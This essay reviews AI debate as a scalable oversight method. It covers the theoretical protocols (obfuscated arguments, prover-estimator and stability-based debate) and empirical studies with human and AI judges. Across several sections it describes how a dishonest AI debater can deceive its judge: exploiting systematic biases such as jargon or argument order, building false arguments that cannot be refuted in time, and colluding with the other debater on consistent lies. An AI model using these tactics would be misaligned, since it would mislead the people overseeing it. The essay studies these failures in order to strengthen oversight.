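When the judge was shown random pixels, its errors were spread fairly evenly across the digits. In the debates, the successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that their rules caused this. The best proof that a digit is not an 8 is a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke, but the honest program couldn't show one because debaters could reveal only pixels that belonged to strokes.

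### Paid by the verdict

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines the rewards mathematically. The first debater's expected payoff is the probability that the judge accepts its side, and the second's is one minus that probability. Neither formula includes a term for truth. The only link to truth is a separate proof that, under the right rules and with a suitable judge, the debater on the correct side can always expect the larger payoff.

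Irving and colleagues admit that training very capable AI systems to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. They considered rewarding both debaters when both were honest, but the developer has no independent way to measure honesty, so the two could agree on a consistent pair of lies and collect the reward. The researchers therefore kept the game competitive to give each debater a reason to expose the other's lies.

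In an AI debate, only the judge's assent counts, so Bob's agreement with Alice does not settle a point. Socrates, by contrast, could use a premise against Polus once Polus had granted it. Irving and colleagues point out that an honest argument in an AI debate may depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. If Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. People often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call *belief bias*.

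A judge with little knowledge may sometimes do well. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long. The debaters narrow it to one step: the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, and so this free functor is unique. Someone who has never heard of a functor can see that the conclusion follows. But Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy, because a step that looks logical may hide a flaw. They also doubt that every good argument breaks down into steps like this, since many judgements require weighing several kinds of evidence together.

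### Careless judges and biased judges

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, say that for debate to work, truthful arguments should have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge. A judge can make many mistakes without removing that advantage, provided they are the right kind. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this.

Suppose the honest debater would win with probability v before an attentive judge. The actual judge stops paying attention in a fraction e of debates, chosen at random, and decides those by tossing a coin. The honest debater now wins with probability

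(1 − e)v + e/2.

If v is 0.7 and e is 0.3, the honest side wins 64 per cent of debates. If e is 0.9, it still wins 52 per cent. Because the coin favours neither side, the honest side wins more than half the debates whenever v is above one half and the judge is at least sometimes attentive. But with e at 0.9, a developer would need over a hundred times as many debates as with an attentive judge to tell the honest side's advantage from chance.

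Now suppose the judge always pays attention but leans towards the false answer. The honest debater wins only if it finds the flaw in the other side's argument, with probability f, and the judge then recognises it as a flaw, with probability q. Honesty therefore wins with probability fq, which is 0.63 if f is 0.9 and q is 0.7. If q falls to 0.5, that probability drops to 0.45, and lying earns more reward on average than honesty. Even an honest debater that found every flaw would then win only half the time, so a cleverer debater would still gain no advantage from honesty.

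Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several judges as one remedy. In this model, the vote helps only if q, each judge's chance of recognising an exposed flaw, is above 0.5. If q is 0.7, a majority of eleven judges who decide independently recognises the flaw about 92 per cent of the time, which raises the honest debater's chance of winning from 63 to 83 per cent. If q is 0.5, the majority does no better than one judge, and if q is 0.4, it recognises the flaw only about 25 per cent of the time.

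So far the liar has not adapted to the judge. Suppose the judge recognises 80 per cent of exposed flaws in plain arguments but only 30 per cent in arguments full of jargon. If four lies in five are plain, q averages 0.7, as before. A debater that learns to use jargon every time lowers q to 0.3, and honesty then wins only 27 per cent of the time, even though the judge is the same. The most important difference between random and systematic errors, it seems to me, is that a debater can learn to exploit only the systematic ones.

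The liar in the digits experiment exploited the judge in this way with 8s and 9s. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* raises a similar worry that, when AI systems do research, optimisation leaves behind mostly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. People have biases that a debater might exploit. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, which did not involve debate, participants became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) set out to test human judges of AI debates for four other weaknesses: anchoring, deference to jargon, overlooking fallacies and a preference for long-winded answers.

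The UK AI Security Institute's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a debate rule for cases where the judge is wrong about a small share of questions and nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and her opponent, Bob, may overwrite the judge's answers to a small share of questions, such as one in a hundred. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives that many errors.

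This is a sensible precaution, but it rules out some good arguments. Bob could defeat a correct count of the primes below a million by overwriting the answer for a single number. A commenter on the post makes a similar objection about determining whether a computer program will ever stop. UK AISI also acknowledges a difficulty with the one-in-a-hundred figure. People may err on only 1 per cent of the questions they ordinarily meet, while trained debaters bring them questions mostly from that 1 per cent.

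### Two rivals and a listener who cannot check

Economists asked a similar question about people long before anyone proposed AI debate. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They assumed the information was verifiable, so a party could withhold it but could not get away with making it up.

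They found that a strategically sophisticated decision maker who knows enough about the subject and about what the parties want may not need competition. Such parents would have wondered why Colin gave only the overall pass rates, and guessed that the figures for beginners favoured Birch. Competition is not generally enough for less sophisticated people, but it can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Birch's owner would gladly have shown the parents the first-attempt figures, and they would only have had to read them. But neither owner would have told them that the college offered cheaper lessons.

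A zero-sum game makes the debaters' interests completely opposed, which is encouraging, but making their claims verifiable is harder. *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) compares three situations in which two fully informed rivals advise someone choosing between two options. If the rivals cannot lie, the listener learns the truth. If they can lie without penalty, the listener learns nothing. If the penalty grows as a lie departs further from the truth, Vaccari finds that under reasonable assumptions the rivals sometimes tell the truth and sometimes exaggerate, so the listener gets only part of the information.

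An AI debater can write a false sentence as easily as a true one. Irving and colleagues recognise the problem, and say that two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees it. A debater is penalised for a lie only when its opponent exposes the lie and the judge agrees, which happens with probability fq in the model above. The central claim of AI debate in effect assumes that this happens often enough.

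The judge may need to check very little. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, found that "surprisingly little provability is needed" when the decision maker knows that the speakers have conflicting preferences. In the cat photograph example, if Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it is not, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't reveal it, the judge can infer that it is green. Being able to check one pixel can therefore deter a debater from lying about any of the others.

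But Bob has to know what colour the pixel is. He and Alice can both see the photograph, just as Vaccari's rivals both know the truth. On harder questions, an opponent may want to expose a mistake but be unable to find it. Irving and colleagues would use the same AI model for both debaters, so that each is strong enough to refute the other's lies. But two copies may also share blind spots, in which case Bob will miss Alice's mistake however much he would gain by pointing it out.

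## False arguments that cannot be refuted in time

Even if Bob does not share Alice's blind spots, he may know that her argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it. He can then tell the judge only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest Bob could say the same about a good argument.

### A mistake nobody can find

*Debate update* describes how Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in 2020, while testing AI debate with people in all the roles. The debaters argued about physics problems, including some about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The researchers wanted judges who reasoned carefully but knew little physics, so they accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

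Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop most of them. Some debaters were evasive, so the new rules made each side state definite claims and had the debaters pursue one objection at a time. Others used a vague word and decided later what it had meant. The researchers countered this with *cross-examination*, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater that was saved earlier in the debate and does not know what has happened since. With people, a teammate who had read only the earlier part could stand in for the copy. The researchers found no remedy for obfuscated arguments.

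To build a false argument that can't be refuted in time, a dishonest debater picks a claim that would probably be true if his answer were right, but is about as likely to be false as true if his answer is wrong. He argues that the claim is true and that his answer follows from it. Since his answer is wrong, at least one of these two statements must be false, but his opponent can't tell which. He then supports each statement in the same way.

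Barnes and Christiano also give a version in pure logic. Suppose F is false and both debaters know it, while A, B and C are statements that neither of them can settle. Alice argues for F from two premises, A and "if A, then F". She supports A with lines 1 and 2, and "if A, then F" with lines 3 and 4:

1. If B, then A.
2. If line 1 is true, then A.
3. If C, then "if A, then F".
4. If line 3 is true, then "if A, then F".

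Logicians count an "if" statement as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Exactly one of the four lines is therefore false, whatever the facts about A, B and C:

| If A is | and | the false line is |
|---|---|---|
| false | B is true | 1 |
| false | B is false | 2 |
| true | C is true | 3 |
| true | C is false | 4 |

Alice can go on splitting each line in two. After ten rounds she has 1,024 lines, only one of which is false. Bob can prove that F is false, but he learns nothing about A, B or C from this, so he has to guess which line to attack. He will guess right less than once in a thousand debates, and Alice will win nearly all the others, even if the judge never makes a mistake. Charmides could at least ask himself which of his three inconsistent statements he believed least, but Bob can't do the same because all 1,024 lines look equally good to him.

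A more familiar example uses RSA-2048, a published number 617 digits long. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. Alice claims that it is prime, because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Bob would have to factor the number to know which half of her argument to dispute. He can offer a proof that the quick test works, but Alice can reply that some step in his proof must be wrong, though she doesn't know which. A judge who checks a few steps of each argument will almost certainly find no error in either.

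Barnes and Christiano think an honest debater could win this dispute by explaining that mistakes in Bob's proof would be easy to find, while factors of RSA-2048 would be hard to find. They saw no such difference in the physics debates, where the honest arguments were also long and fragile. One had about thirty claims with less than half of it written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. An expert may sense from long practice that an argument is suspicious but be unable to explain why to a layperson.

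This evidence comes from a small set of physics problems, and the researchers say in the discussion under the post that they had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws. But people built these arguments without being trained to, and an AI system rewarded for winning would have much more practice.

### Writing everything out

One solution is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob can then redo each step and point to one that is wrong. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* develops this into a protocol that guarantees the honest debater can win with not much more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human rulings it needs does not grow with the length of the argument.

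Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn, and tells Alice to review the published trials but leave out any with clear methodological flaws. Alice records her reason for every step of the review. She leaves out one trial, and estimates that three quarters of people would say it has a clear flaw. If Bob objects, human raters look only at that trial. Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters, and otherwise Bob wins.

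Small errors in estimates like these can add up over a long review. The guarantee therefore applies only if a small change in the probability of each ruling changes the probability of the final answer by at most K times as much. The number of rulings needed to settle an objection grows with K squared. With the constants in the published protocol, it is about 20 million when K is 1, though a tighter proof would presumably make it far smaller.

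A more serious limit is that Alice has to write everything out. For a large piece of software, she would have to document how and why every part works before Bob replied. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that an AI system may reach an answer in a short computation, while the version a person could check is too long even for the AI system to produce. The 2018 game was attractive because it avoided this problem. Alice could defend her count of the primes below a million in about twenty rounds without listing them.

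The judge needs to read very little, so the judge's time is not the main obstacle. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. For a written-out computation of a million steps, cross-examination reduces this to the 23 bits mentioned earlier. The judge could not read many fewer. If a judge reads k bits, choosing each based on those already read, at most about 2ᵏ bits could ever affect the verdict. So if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, k must be at least 20.

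These figures leave out the length of what Alice writes and the effort Bob spends looking for the mistake. In an obfuscated argument, the judge would read the 23 bits if Bob pointed to them, but Bob doesn't know which ones they are.

### Odds instead of objections

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to splitting claims into parts, but no longer ask Bob to find the false one. Alice is the *prover* and Bob the *estimator*:

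1. Alice answers the question, and Bob says how likely he thinks a "yes" is to be right.
2. Alice splits the claim into parts.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the parts, including how their truth depends on one another.
4. Alice picks a part where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They split that part in the same way, and continue until a person can judge what is left.

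Alice gains when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error and loses when she gets it wrong. In each round before the last, the protocol compares Bob's probability for a claim with the probability implied by those he gave its parts. In the last round, it compares his probability with the human ruling.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts that must all be true for the claim to hold. One part is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is 90 per cent likely to be true. Alice picks a part and says that 90 per cent is too low. She gains 0.1 if the part is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she gains nothing, and she would do no better by saying that 90 per cent was too high, so Bob can defend his position without finding the mistake.

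A dishonest Bob could treat a true claim in the same way. If all ten parts are true, he can still say that exactly one is false. He is completely wrong about the claim but only 10 percentage points off on each part, so Alice gains little by catching him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a true argument to be *stable*. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ times ε, where ρ (rho) is a fixed number. With ten parts that must all be true, ρ is 10. A smaller ρ is better because Bob then has to make larger errors on the parts to deny the whole. The rewards also grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that when Alice finally catches him, she gains more than she lost earlier.

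They proved that an honest Alice with a stable argument can win against any Bob, provided she knows the answer to every part. If she is dishonest, there is a Bob with somewhat more computing power who can keep her average reward low, whether or not her argument is stable. So if a true argument is unstable, the developer loses a correct answer but does not accept a false one. That is the safer failure, but a developer who kept losing correct answers might give up on the method.

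How much more computation Bob needs depends on how many parts Alice uses in each step. His computation grows with 2 to the power of 3q, where q is the number of parts, and for ten parts that factor is about a billion. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so Alice might still get away with a lie on some of them. The biggest problem is that Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, and the proof constructs it by a procedure that nobody could run, because each step uses the true answers. We know that a suitable strategy exists, but training would have to find it.

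Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried this with two copies of a language model with a billion parameters, very small by current standards. The models debated reading-comprehension questions for up to 100 rounds of training, and larger models made the final rulings. The prover exploited weaknesses in the estimator, or the debates became uninformative, and the models did not settle into honest play. Guan and Hou argue that the model's size is not the only problem, but an experiment with one small model can't show that. Before training, their estimator sometimes failed even to produce a valid probability. They also trained it directly on how well its probabilities matched the rulings, rather than on the reward in the theorem.

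An earlier version of the theorem's proof defined stability using the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found the error and fixed it. Experts do find flaws in long arguments, but sometimes only after publication.

### Checking at random

Those three researchers and Brown-Cohen have also designed a simpler, improved version of this protocol. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a part at random, with probabilities he works out from the argument's structure, and the debate moves on to that part. A person judges what is left at the end.

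Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent doing social science research. Everyone has agreed to accept an assumption if most of the relevant papers are sound and support it. Say there are 99 papers, and Alice claims that 66 of them are sound and support the assumption. If fewer than half of the 99 actually qualify, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob checks one of the 66 at random and has about a one-in-four chance of finding an error. If Alice had claimed only 50 papers, a single error could decide the matter, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

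| Papers Alice claims, out of 99 | False ones, at least, if she is wrong | Chance that one random check finds one | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |

In this example, the sensitivity is the number of papers Alice claims divided by the number that would have to be false to overturn her conclusion. The general measure is *fractional block sensitivity*, which Li and colleagues showed to be equivalent to the stability of the earlier protocol. Each part of the argument gets a weight, and any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion must weigh at least 1 in total. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest possible combined weight of all the parts under this condition. Each of the 66 papers weighs 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If Bob picks a part with probability proportional to its weight, he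 has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false one whenever the conclusion is wrong.

An argument usually has several levels. Whether a paper is sound might depend on whether most of 99 smaller points hold, each of those on whether most of 99 more hold, and so on for three levels. With a sensitivity of 4 at each level, one run of the debate catches a false claim at least 1 time in 64 (4 × 4 × 4). About 190 independent runs would catch it with 95 per cent probability, whereas checking everything would mean checking 970,299 final points (99 × 99 × 99). If the judge never errs, an honest Alice wins all 190 runs, so a single loss shows that Alice was dishonest.

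Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if people can only answer questions about the final points. In this example, any method that is right 95 per cent of the time needs at least 58 human rulings. Their protocol keeps the advantages of the prover-estimator version and removes some of its weaknesses. It works on each question rather than on average, and each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does.

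In the 2018 game, Bob contradicted the false argument and knew which step was false. Now he needs to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know anything about the papers. He is more like an auditor who picks receipts out of a box. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) designed protocols that use a single AI system and no opponent like Bob. They object that AI debate relies on two equally able systems, properly motivated to oppose each other, one of which tells the truth. If a result would survive a small share of wrong answers, their judge can spot-check the answers and use mathematical tests for the rest.

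Debate is still useful, because Chen and colleagues need an exact description of the whole computation in advance, whereas Alice can decide how to split her claim as she goes along. They also cite a proof that no method with a single system works for every computation that relies on human answers, because the judge would have to check every answer if the result depended on all of them. But their work suggests that much of the protection here comes from stability rather than opposition.

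Requiring stability also excludes many arguments. Every step of a mathematical proof has to be right, so the sensitivity is as high as the number of steps. Bob's objection would defeat Alice's false argument about RSA-2048, but it would also defeat a correct proof with the same structure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having computers check the mathematical parts and keeping debate for the rest. Li and colleagues think we should be very suspicious of any other argument that relies on fuzzy human judgements and would fail if one of them were wrong.

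That is fair for 50 papers out of 99, but harder to accept for a computer program, where one bad line among thousands can let an attacker in. Tests can make an argument about a program less fragile, since several may cover the same behaviour, but they can all miss the same line. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments small enough or robust enough to check this way.

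### What counts as a right answer

All these theorems treat human judgement as an *oracle*, the term in complexity theory for a source that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. The correct answer to a large question is whatever follows from the oracle's answers to small ones. In the simpler versions, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. In others its answers vary, and the correct answer to the large question depends on how often it answers yes to the small ones.

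The caffeine example shows what this involves. If three quarters of raters would see a flaw in a perfectly good trial, Alice wins by predicting that three quarters of them will. By the standards of the theorem she has told the truth. In effect the raters have voted on the trial, which is the sort of evidence Socrates refused to accept from Polus. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* acknowledges that human judgement is fallible in many ways, and leaves open what happens when the oracle is wrong about some of the questions. (Even with a reliable oracle, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out, debaters can often choose which true claims to present.)

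A developer can deal with scattered mistakes by the judge. Suppose the judge gets 1 per cent of rulings wrong at random in the debates about the papers. An honest Alice would lose about two of her 190 runs, and there is an 85 per cent chance that she would lose at least one, so a single loss no longer proves that she lied. A lying Alice whom Bob catches 1 time in 64 would lose about five. Over roughly 900 runs, a developer could tell the two apart with less than a 5 per cent chance of error in either direction. Stability also helps, because with a sensitivity of 4 and at most a 1 per cent chance that each answer is wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4 per cent chance of changing, even if the mistakes come in clusters.

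A judge with a systematic bias makes the same mistake whenever the bias applies, rather than with a small chance on each question. Suppose the judge cannot see what is wrong with a certain statistical method, and that the 17 false papers among Alice's 66 all use it. Bob still picks one of them about a quarter of the time, but the judge rules for Alice whenever he does, so she never loses, no matter how many times they repeat the debate. If the judge had been wrong about only 16 papers, the remaining 50 would still have been a majority and the conclusion would have been true. Stability therefore protects a conclusion against errors in a few of its parts, but it does not limit how many parts a single bias can affect. Since Alice decides how to split the claim, she can learn to split it into parts that the judge gets wrong.

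The papers may also all be wrong for the same reason. If they reuse one misleading set of data, each might look sound on its own, and a majority vote would count them as 66 separate pieces of evidence. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* says that existing methods such as debate have no good way to combine correlated evidence like this. It predicts that the problem will get worse when AI systems do the research, because they share training data and sometimes the same underlying model. Li and colleagues assume that everyone has agreed beforehand on how conclusions about the parts determine the conclusion about the whole. That agreed rule is an accepted premise in Aristotle's sense, and it may be false.

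A developer would therefore like to know how often human judges are wrong, and about what. UK AISI's proposal lets Bob overwrite a small share of the judge's answers, and it depends on choosing that share well. A commenter on the post asks how anyone could measure the judges' error rate when nobody knows the right answers to many of the questions. One suggestion in reply is to give some of the questions to larger teams with more expertise and much more time, and compare the results. The other is to raise the share Bob may overwrite until the method is no longer useful for its intended work, then lower it slightly. That would tell the developer how much error the method can tolerate, but it wouldn't measure the judges' error rate.

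## Whether hearing both sides makes judges more accurate

Researchers can measure how often judges are wrong by asking them questions whose answers the researchers already know. Since 2023, several teams have done this with AI debate, comparing judges who hear both sides with judges who hear one side or none.

### When the judge cannot see the evidence

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people in every role. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters. The judge saw only a question about the story, two possible answers, and whatever short quotations the debaters chose to show, which the software marked as genuine. Judges chose the right answer in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies, although an average debate revealed only 3.5 per cent of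 the story.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage (judges were right 78 per cent of the time with debate and 80 per cent with consultancy). One reason seems to be that GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers, so judges could often reject them without hearing an opponent. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 60 per cent of the time when a human consultant did.

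In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one a model rated most persuasive.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

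AI judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. An AI judge that could read the story was right about 93 per cent of the time, so debate was still a poor substitute for reading. Khan and colleagues also say their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without genuine quotations, a debater could have invented a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not have known.

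These judges were in much the same position as the parents at Colin's talk, who lacked figures that Birch's owner could have supplied.

### When nothing is hidden

Correcting a belief is harder than supplying a missing fact. A judge who has never heard of a story has no reason to resist a genuine quotation from it. Someone who already has an opinion must decide that the new argument is better than their reasons for holding it, and they may have seen all the evidence before. Callicles heard every argument Socrates had and was still not quite convinced. Michael and colleagues did not test whether debate can correct a belief, because in 91 per cent of their debates the judge started out between 45 and 55 per cent confident in each answer.

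Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions in subjects including mathematics, logic and science. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four AI models, three of them weaker, judged. When the questions were about an article that only the debaters could see, debate helped every judge but the weakest. All four judges did better when they read the article themselves than with debate.

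On the other text questions, the judge had the same information as the debaters, and debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 did better after a debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no reliable change, and the weakest judge did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse when it judged copies of itself.

Debate still beat consultancy in all these tests, but Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably easy to beat. The experimenters made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right half the time. They also looked separately at the cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. In those cases, a judge who always believed it would have been right 84 per cent of the time on text questions with nothing hidden.

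Such a consultant has no opponent to point out its mistakes, and judges found it about equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When an opponent was present, judges noticed many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people had strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims such as that home-made cloth masks work less well than surgical masks. (Believing that masks work does not tell you whether this is true.) GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. The judges answered before and after each session, and their accuracy changed as follows:

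| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The paper's abstract gives improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones. These figures compare accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy, and the second difference is small enough to be chance. Debate itself raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The two figures differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges somewhat more accurate.

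How accurate judges are with a consultant depends on how often the consultant is right. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after hearing a consultant argue for the truth, and 37 per cent of the time after hearing one argue for a falsehood. They would therefore have done as well with a consultant that was right on about 70 per cent of the claims as they did with debate, provided its honest mistakes were no more convincing than the falsehoods it was told to argue for. So on claims like these, debate is mainly useful when judges cannot count on an adviser to be right that often.

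Carro and colleagues looked for subjects on which people would have weaker opinions. They will present their study at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2026, according to El Cronista. It involved 507 people in five experiments on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. The experimenters first asked each person a general question, such as whether anyone had built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They then asked a more specific one, such as whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or just gave up researching them.

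Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the specific question over three rounds, in turns of up to 100 words, and each person read only one debate. In the debate about aircraft, the debater with the true answer pointed out that Concorde had begun commercial flights in 1976. Its opponent replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Only readers who remembered Concorde could settle this, because the debate included no verified quotations and the experimenters had told people not to look anything up.

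Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.25 to 48.75 per cent. The rise after debate is statistically significant, but there are two reasons for caution. The debate group was already ten points less accurate before hearing any arguments, so it had more mistakes to correct. And 57.6 per cent is only 53 right answers out of 92, a score that guessing by coin toss would match or beat about one time in eleven.

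The same study has better evidence from another 232 people, who read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with others. With them included, the accuracy of the 324 people who read a debate rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent. This gain of 10 points is smaller than the headline figure of 16, but I find it more believable because these people started at about the same level as the consultancy group. Also, 324 people guessing at random would score this well only about once in a thousand tries. The comparison with consultancy is still uncertain because that group had only 80 people.

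We can also see how people changed their minds:

| | After debate (324 people) | After consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Began wrong and corrected themselves | 58 of 167 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Began right and gave up the right answer | 25 of 157 (16%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate did not correct mistakes any more often than consultancy did, but it led fewer people to abandon a correct answer. Consultants talked nearly half of the people who began with the right answer into giving it up. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern when the topic was COVID-19. Judges who had been right gave up their answer much less often after a debate, while mistaken judges showed no reliable difference in how often they corrected themselves. In both studies, hearing the other side mostly protected people from being misled. This is partly a result of the design, since half the consultants were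 arguing for something false, but a developer who cannot tell when a model is wrong needs this kind of protection.

In the group of 92, those who had got the general question wrong improved their accuracy on the specific one from 20 to 44 per cent, which is still worse than guessing. People became more confident whether or not they became more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 58 to 68 out of 100 after debate, and from 57 to 73 after consultancy, even though consultancy had not made them more accurate.

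### AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. These are the results for judges without any instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
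| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the larger models probably knew most of these facts from training. These models therefore had little to gain from debate, but the debater with the false answer could still confuse them.

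Gemma's accuracy fell because it favoured whichever argument came first. It was right 68 per cent of the time when the argument for the true answer came first, and 27 per cent of the time when it came second. A debater could exploit this systematic error without knowing anything about the subject. The other two small models also favoured the first argument, at least when the experimenters told them what to believe, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not.

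To imitate people with opinions, the experimenters also instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false general view. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 slightly further towards whichever view it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 per cent with a true view and fell from 13 to 8 per cent with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false view, however, rose from 4 to 20 per cent. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the model to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to the false view may just have been following the first instruction.

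### Juries

Since a single judge is often wrong, a developer might use several. To estimate how well voting would work, Carro and colleagues took people who had already answered individually and sorted them into 72 groups of three, with everyone in a group having read the same debate. The majority answer was right in 43.1 per cent of the groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. Giving more weight to confident people's answers raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 per cent.

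Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same result. If three people judge independently and each is right 58.6 per cent of the time, a majority of them will be right 62.8 per cent of the time. So we don't need to suppose that groups have any special insight to explain the result. Voting would still reduce accuracy on questions that most people get wrong.

In one experiment, 127 people answered alone and then discussed the debate in small groups. Discussion did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

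The AI panels did worse when they had to agree. Each panel contained three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The experimenters gave two of them one general view and the third the opposite view. The majority view was false in about half the panels, so overall accuracy was bound to be near 50 per cent. The majority was right in 48.96 per cent of panels after the debate, and in 44.04 per cent after a discussion that had to end in consensus.

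Most of the loss in accuracy came from members giving in to the majority. When a panel had to agree, 54 per cent of the members who had been outvoted after the debate changed their answer, compared with 25 per cent when it did not have to. Accuracy fell even in panels whose majority was right, from 92.6 to 81.9 per cent, and stayed at about 8 per cent in panels whose majority was wrong.

The fall in accuracy is less alarming than it looks, because the researchers counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, as about 16 of the 386 did. 24 panels went from right to wrong and 5 went from wrong to right, so up to two thirds of the 24 may have reached no verdict. A developer can withhold the reward when a panel reaches no verdict, which does much less harm than rewarding a falsehood.

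Panels of seven judges drawn from different models became more accurate during discussion, from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, when they did not have to agree. Panels of seven copies of one model became slightly less accurate. The mixed panels also had invented personal backgrounds, such as a religion and a political party, so we can't tell whether the mix of models or the backgrounds explains the difference. But it makes sense that copies of one model would be bad at correcting one another, since they tend to make the same mistakes.

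### Checking a critic or taking its word

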